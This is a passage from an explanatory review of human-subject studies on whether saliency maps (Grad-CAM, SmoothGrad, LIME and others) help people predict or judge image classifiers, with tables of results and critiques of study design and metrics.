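Maps could also help people work out a general rule that applies to new photographs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants, about 240 of whom remained in each of three experiments after screening. Each person studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones, and did this three times. Maps appeared only with the photographs to study. The score for a method after $K$ study photographs was

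$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\Pr(\text{a person trained with maps matches the network})}{\Pr(\text{a person trained without maps matches the network})} .$$

A score above 1 means that the maps helped. The experiments differed in what people had to find out:

- Huskies and wolves: a network trained on biased photographs relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: a network distinguished two plant families that can't be told apart by leaf shape, so people had to look for details such as veins and edges.
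- Foxes: ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to predict when.

In the first and third experiments, the network misclassified half of the photographs, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. The table gives the scores over all three rounds.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
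| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps helped most with the huskies and wolves. People correctly predicted the network's output about 82 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 62 percent without maps. For leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no maps. Grad-CAM may have been at a disadvantage there because its grid is too coarse to show a vein. No method helped with the foxes.

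Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method. It was the only one with a significant benefit in both successful experiments, though Grad-CAM had a higher average score across them (1.22 versus 1.17).

The researchers looked for reasons why maps failed on the foxes. Low faithfulness was not the cause, since the fox maps scored no lower than the others on a deletion test. Across the experiments, the methods that did best on this test were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Usefulness was more closely related to how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether their shape, size or colour did. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, and the network changed along with the photographs.

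The theory of Yang and colleagues makes the same prediction for the foxes. People would draw nearly the same map to justify "kit fox" and "red fox", so the difference in similarity is close to zero and the map doesn't change their expectation. But the theory has trouble explaining the husky result. People would draw the animal for both classes, and a map of the snow resembles neither drawing, yet maps helped most in this case. Participants had evidently learned from several examples that snow meant "wolf". The formula treats each photograph separately, so it doesn't account for this learning.

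### When ratings, performance and metrics disagree

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used three kinds of evaluation to compare Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on ResNet50. They analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. Then they judged which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

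| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier, 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements of single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
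| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Sparseness (lower is better, according to Kares and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Change under small image changes (lower is better) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Share of map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

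Monotonicity measures how closely increases in the class score follow the map's values as pixels are added back to the image. Sparseness and entropy measure how concentrated the map's values are.

The three kinds of evaluation gave different results. The ratings showed no significant difference between the methods. Grad-CAM was best on both tasks. Its lead over LIME was significant on both, but its lead over guided backpropagation was significant only on estimated accuracy. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. Kares and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that people would prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it, but they replaced this with open questions after finding that research on the importance of edges was more divided than they had thought.

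Grad-CAM's lead on the tasks may come partly from how the researchers drew the maps. The photograph was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's maps, faint behind LIME's, and missing behind guided backpropagation's. All participants could also see the original photograph above the map, but those shown guided backpropagation had to match the two by eye.

No group did the tasks without maps, so it isn't clear that any of the methods helped. If the six photographs were a random sample of each class, people would probably have made fewer mistakes by answering "correct" every time, because ResNet50 gets roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs right.

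Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits in which faithfulness matters most. This is hard to accept because the method failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A method can evidently score well on deletion and monotonicity and still fail that test.

The researchers also tested whether each metric predicted how well people estimated the model's accuracy on a class. People made better estimates when guided backpropagation and LIME maps had better deletion scores, and when a larger share of a Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation map fell inside the object's bounding box. For several other metrics, worse scores seemed to go with better estimates. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people made better estimates when the maps were less stable.

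These relationships are doubtful for two reasons. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. A class that was hard to judge for some unrelated reason could therefore produce a significant result. The sparseness scale also seems to be reversed. It ranks the three methods in exactly the opposite order to entropy, although both are supposed to give better scores to concentrated maps. The software the researchers used normally computes sparseness as a Gini index, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated. If the sparseness values are read that way, guided backpropagation scores best on five metrics, and the odd finding that less concentrated maps helped people disappears for guided backpropagation and LIME.

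### Tasks, images and errors

Mixed results like these are typical. Of the 68 user studies that Müller reviewed, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55.3 percent of these, worsened it in 29.8 percent and made no difference in 70.2 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because many studies found different effects in different conditions. They don't measure how large the effects were.

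Much of the variation depended on the task. Maps often helped when people had to understand the network, most consistently when they had to detect biases. Maps also helped people work out how a network succeeded at a difficult distinction, as with the leaves, but not why a network confused similar classes.

When people classified images themselves with a network's help, maps rarely improved their accuracy. This was true for everyday objects, similar bird species and most medical images. The exception was people who saw maps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart, who did better on a later test. Müller argues that maps help when people need to know where to look, which isn't the case when they estimate someone's age from a photograph. They already know where the wrinkles are, but not how to judge an age from them.

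When people were trying to understand the network, saliency maps usually helped more if its prediction was wrong, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. When people were classifying images, maps helped only if the network was right. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present but led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

Whether maps helped people recognise a faulty network also depended on the kind of fault. In one study, maps helped when the network relied on a misleading association in its training images. They didn't help when the network had learned from wrong labels, had some of its weights reset, or received images unlike its training data. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and look only at the predicted label.

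In the few studies that compared types of image, maps were easier to use when a single object defined the class than when the class depended on the whole scene or on how objects were arranged.

Of the studies Müller reviewed, 43 percent used ResNets, 21 percent used VGG networks and 13 percent used Inception networks, all of them convolutional. Müller could not analyse architecture as a factor, so it remains unclear whether these findings apply to transformers.

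### Why agreement can mislead

A saliency map can closely match the one people would draw without improving their predictions or judgements, because people already expect the network to be right for the same reasons they would be. A map that matches their drawing for the true class strengthens this expectation even when the network is wrong.

Müller describes an experiment in which well-placed saliency maps led people to agree with a model's predictions whether or not they were correct. Suppose a network labels a kit fox as a red fox, and its map covers the fox's head. The map agrees almost perfectly with what people would mark, and it may also be faithful, since the network could well have used the head. Someone checking the prediction will probably still accept the wrong label.

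Agreement may still be informative about a whole class. Kares and colleagues found that people estimated a class's accuracy better when more of the map fell inside the object's box, with two of the methods. Kim and colleagues found no such relationship between the map's position and people's confidence in single predictions. A network that relies on the object may be right more often overall, but people can't tell from this which of its predictions are wrong. Kares and colleagues' result could also be a coincidence, since they tested only 12 classes.

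Saliency maps also cannot show some shortcuts. If a network identifies horses partly by the brightness or contrast of the whole photograph, no single region contains that evidence. The map may then mark the horse, and people will conclude that the network recognises horses by their shape. Participants who saw maps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study may have been at risk of this mistake, since they paid less attention to general properties of the image than those without maps.

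When a shortcut has a location in the image, poor agreement between the saliency map and human perception reveals it. Labarta and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "horse" because of a photographer's tag in the bottom left corner. A map that marks the tag looks nothing like what a person would draw and would alert a careful user to the problem. But a participant in their study who rejected the prediction for this reason would have lost a point, because the label was correct. A study meant to reward people for finding shortcuts would have to ask participants what the network relied on as well as whether it was right.
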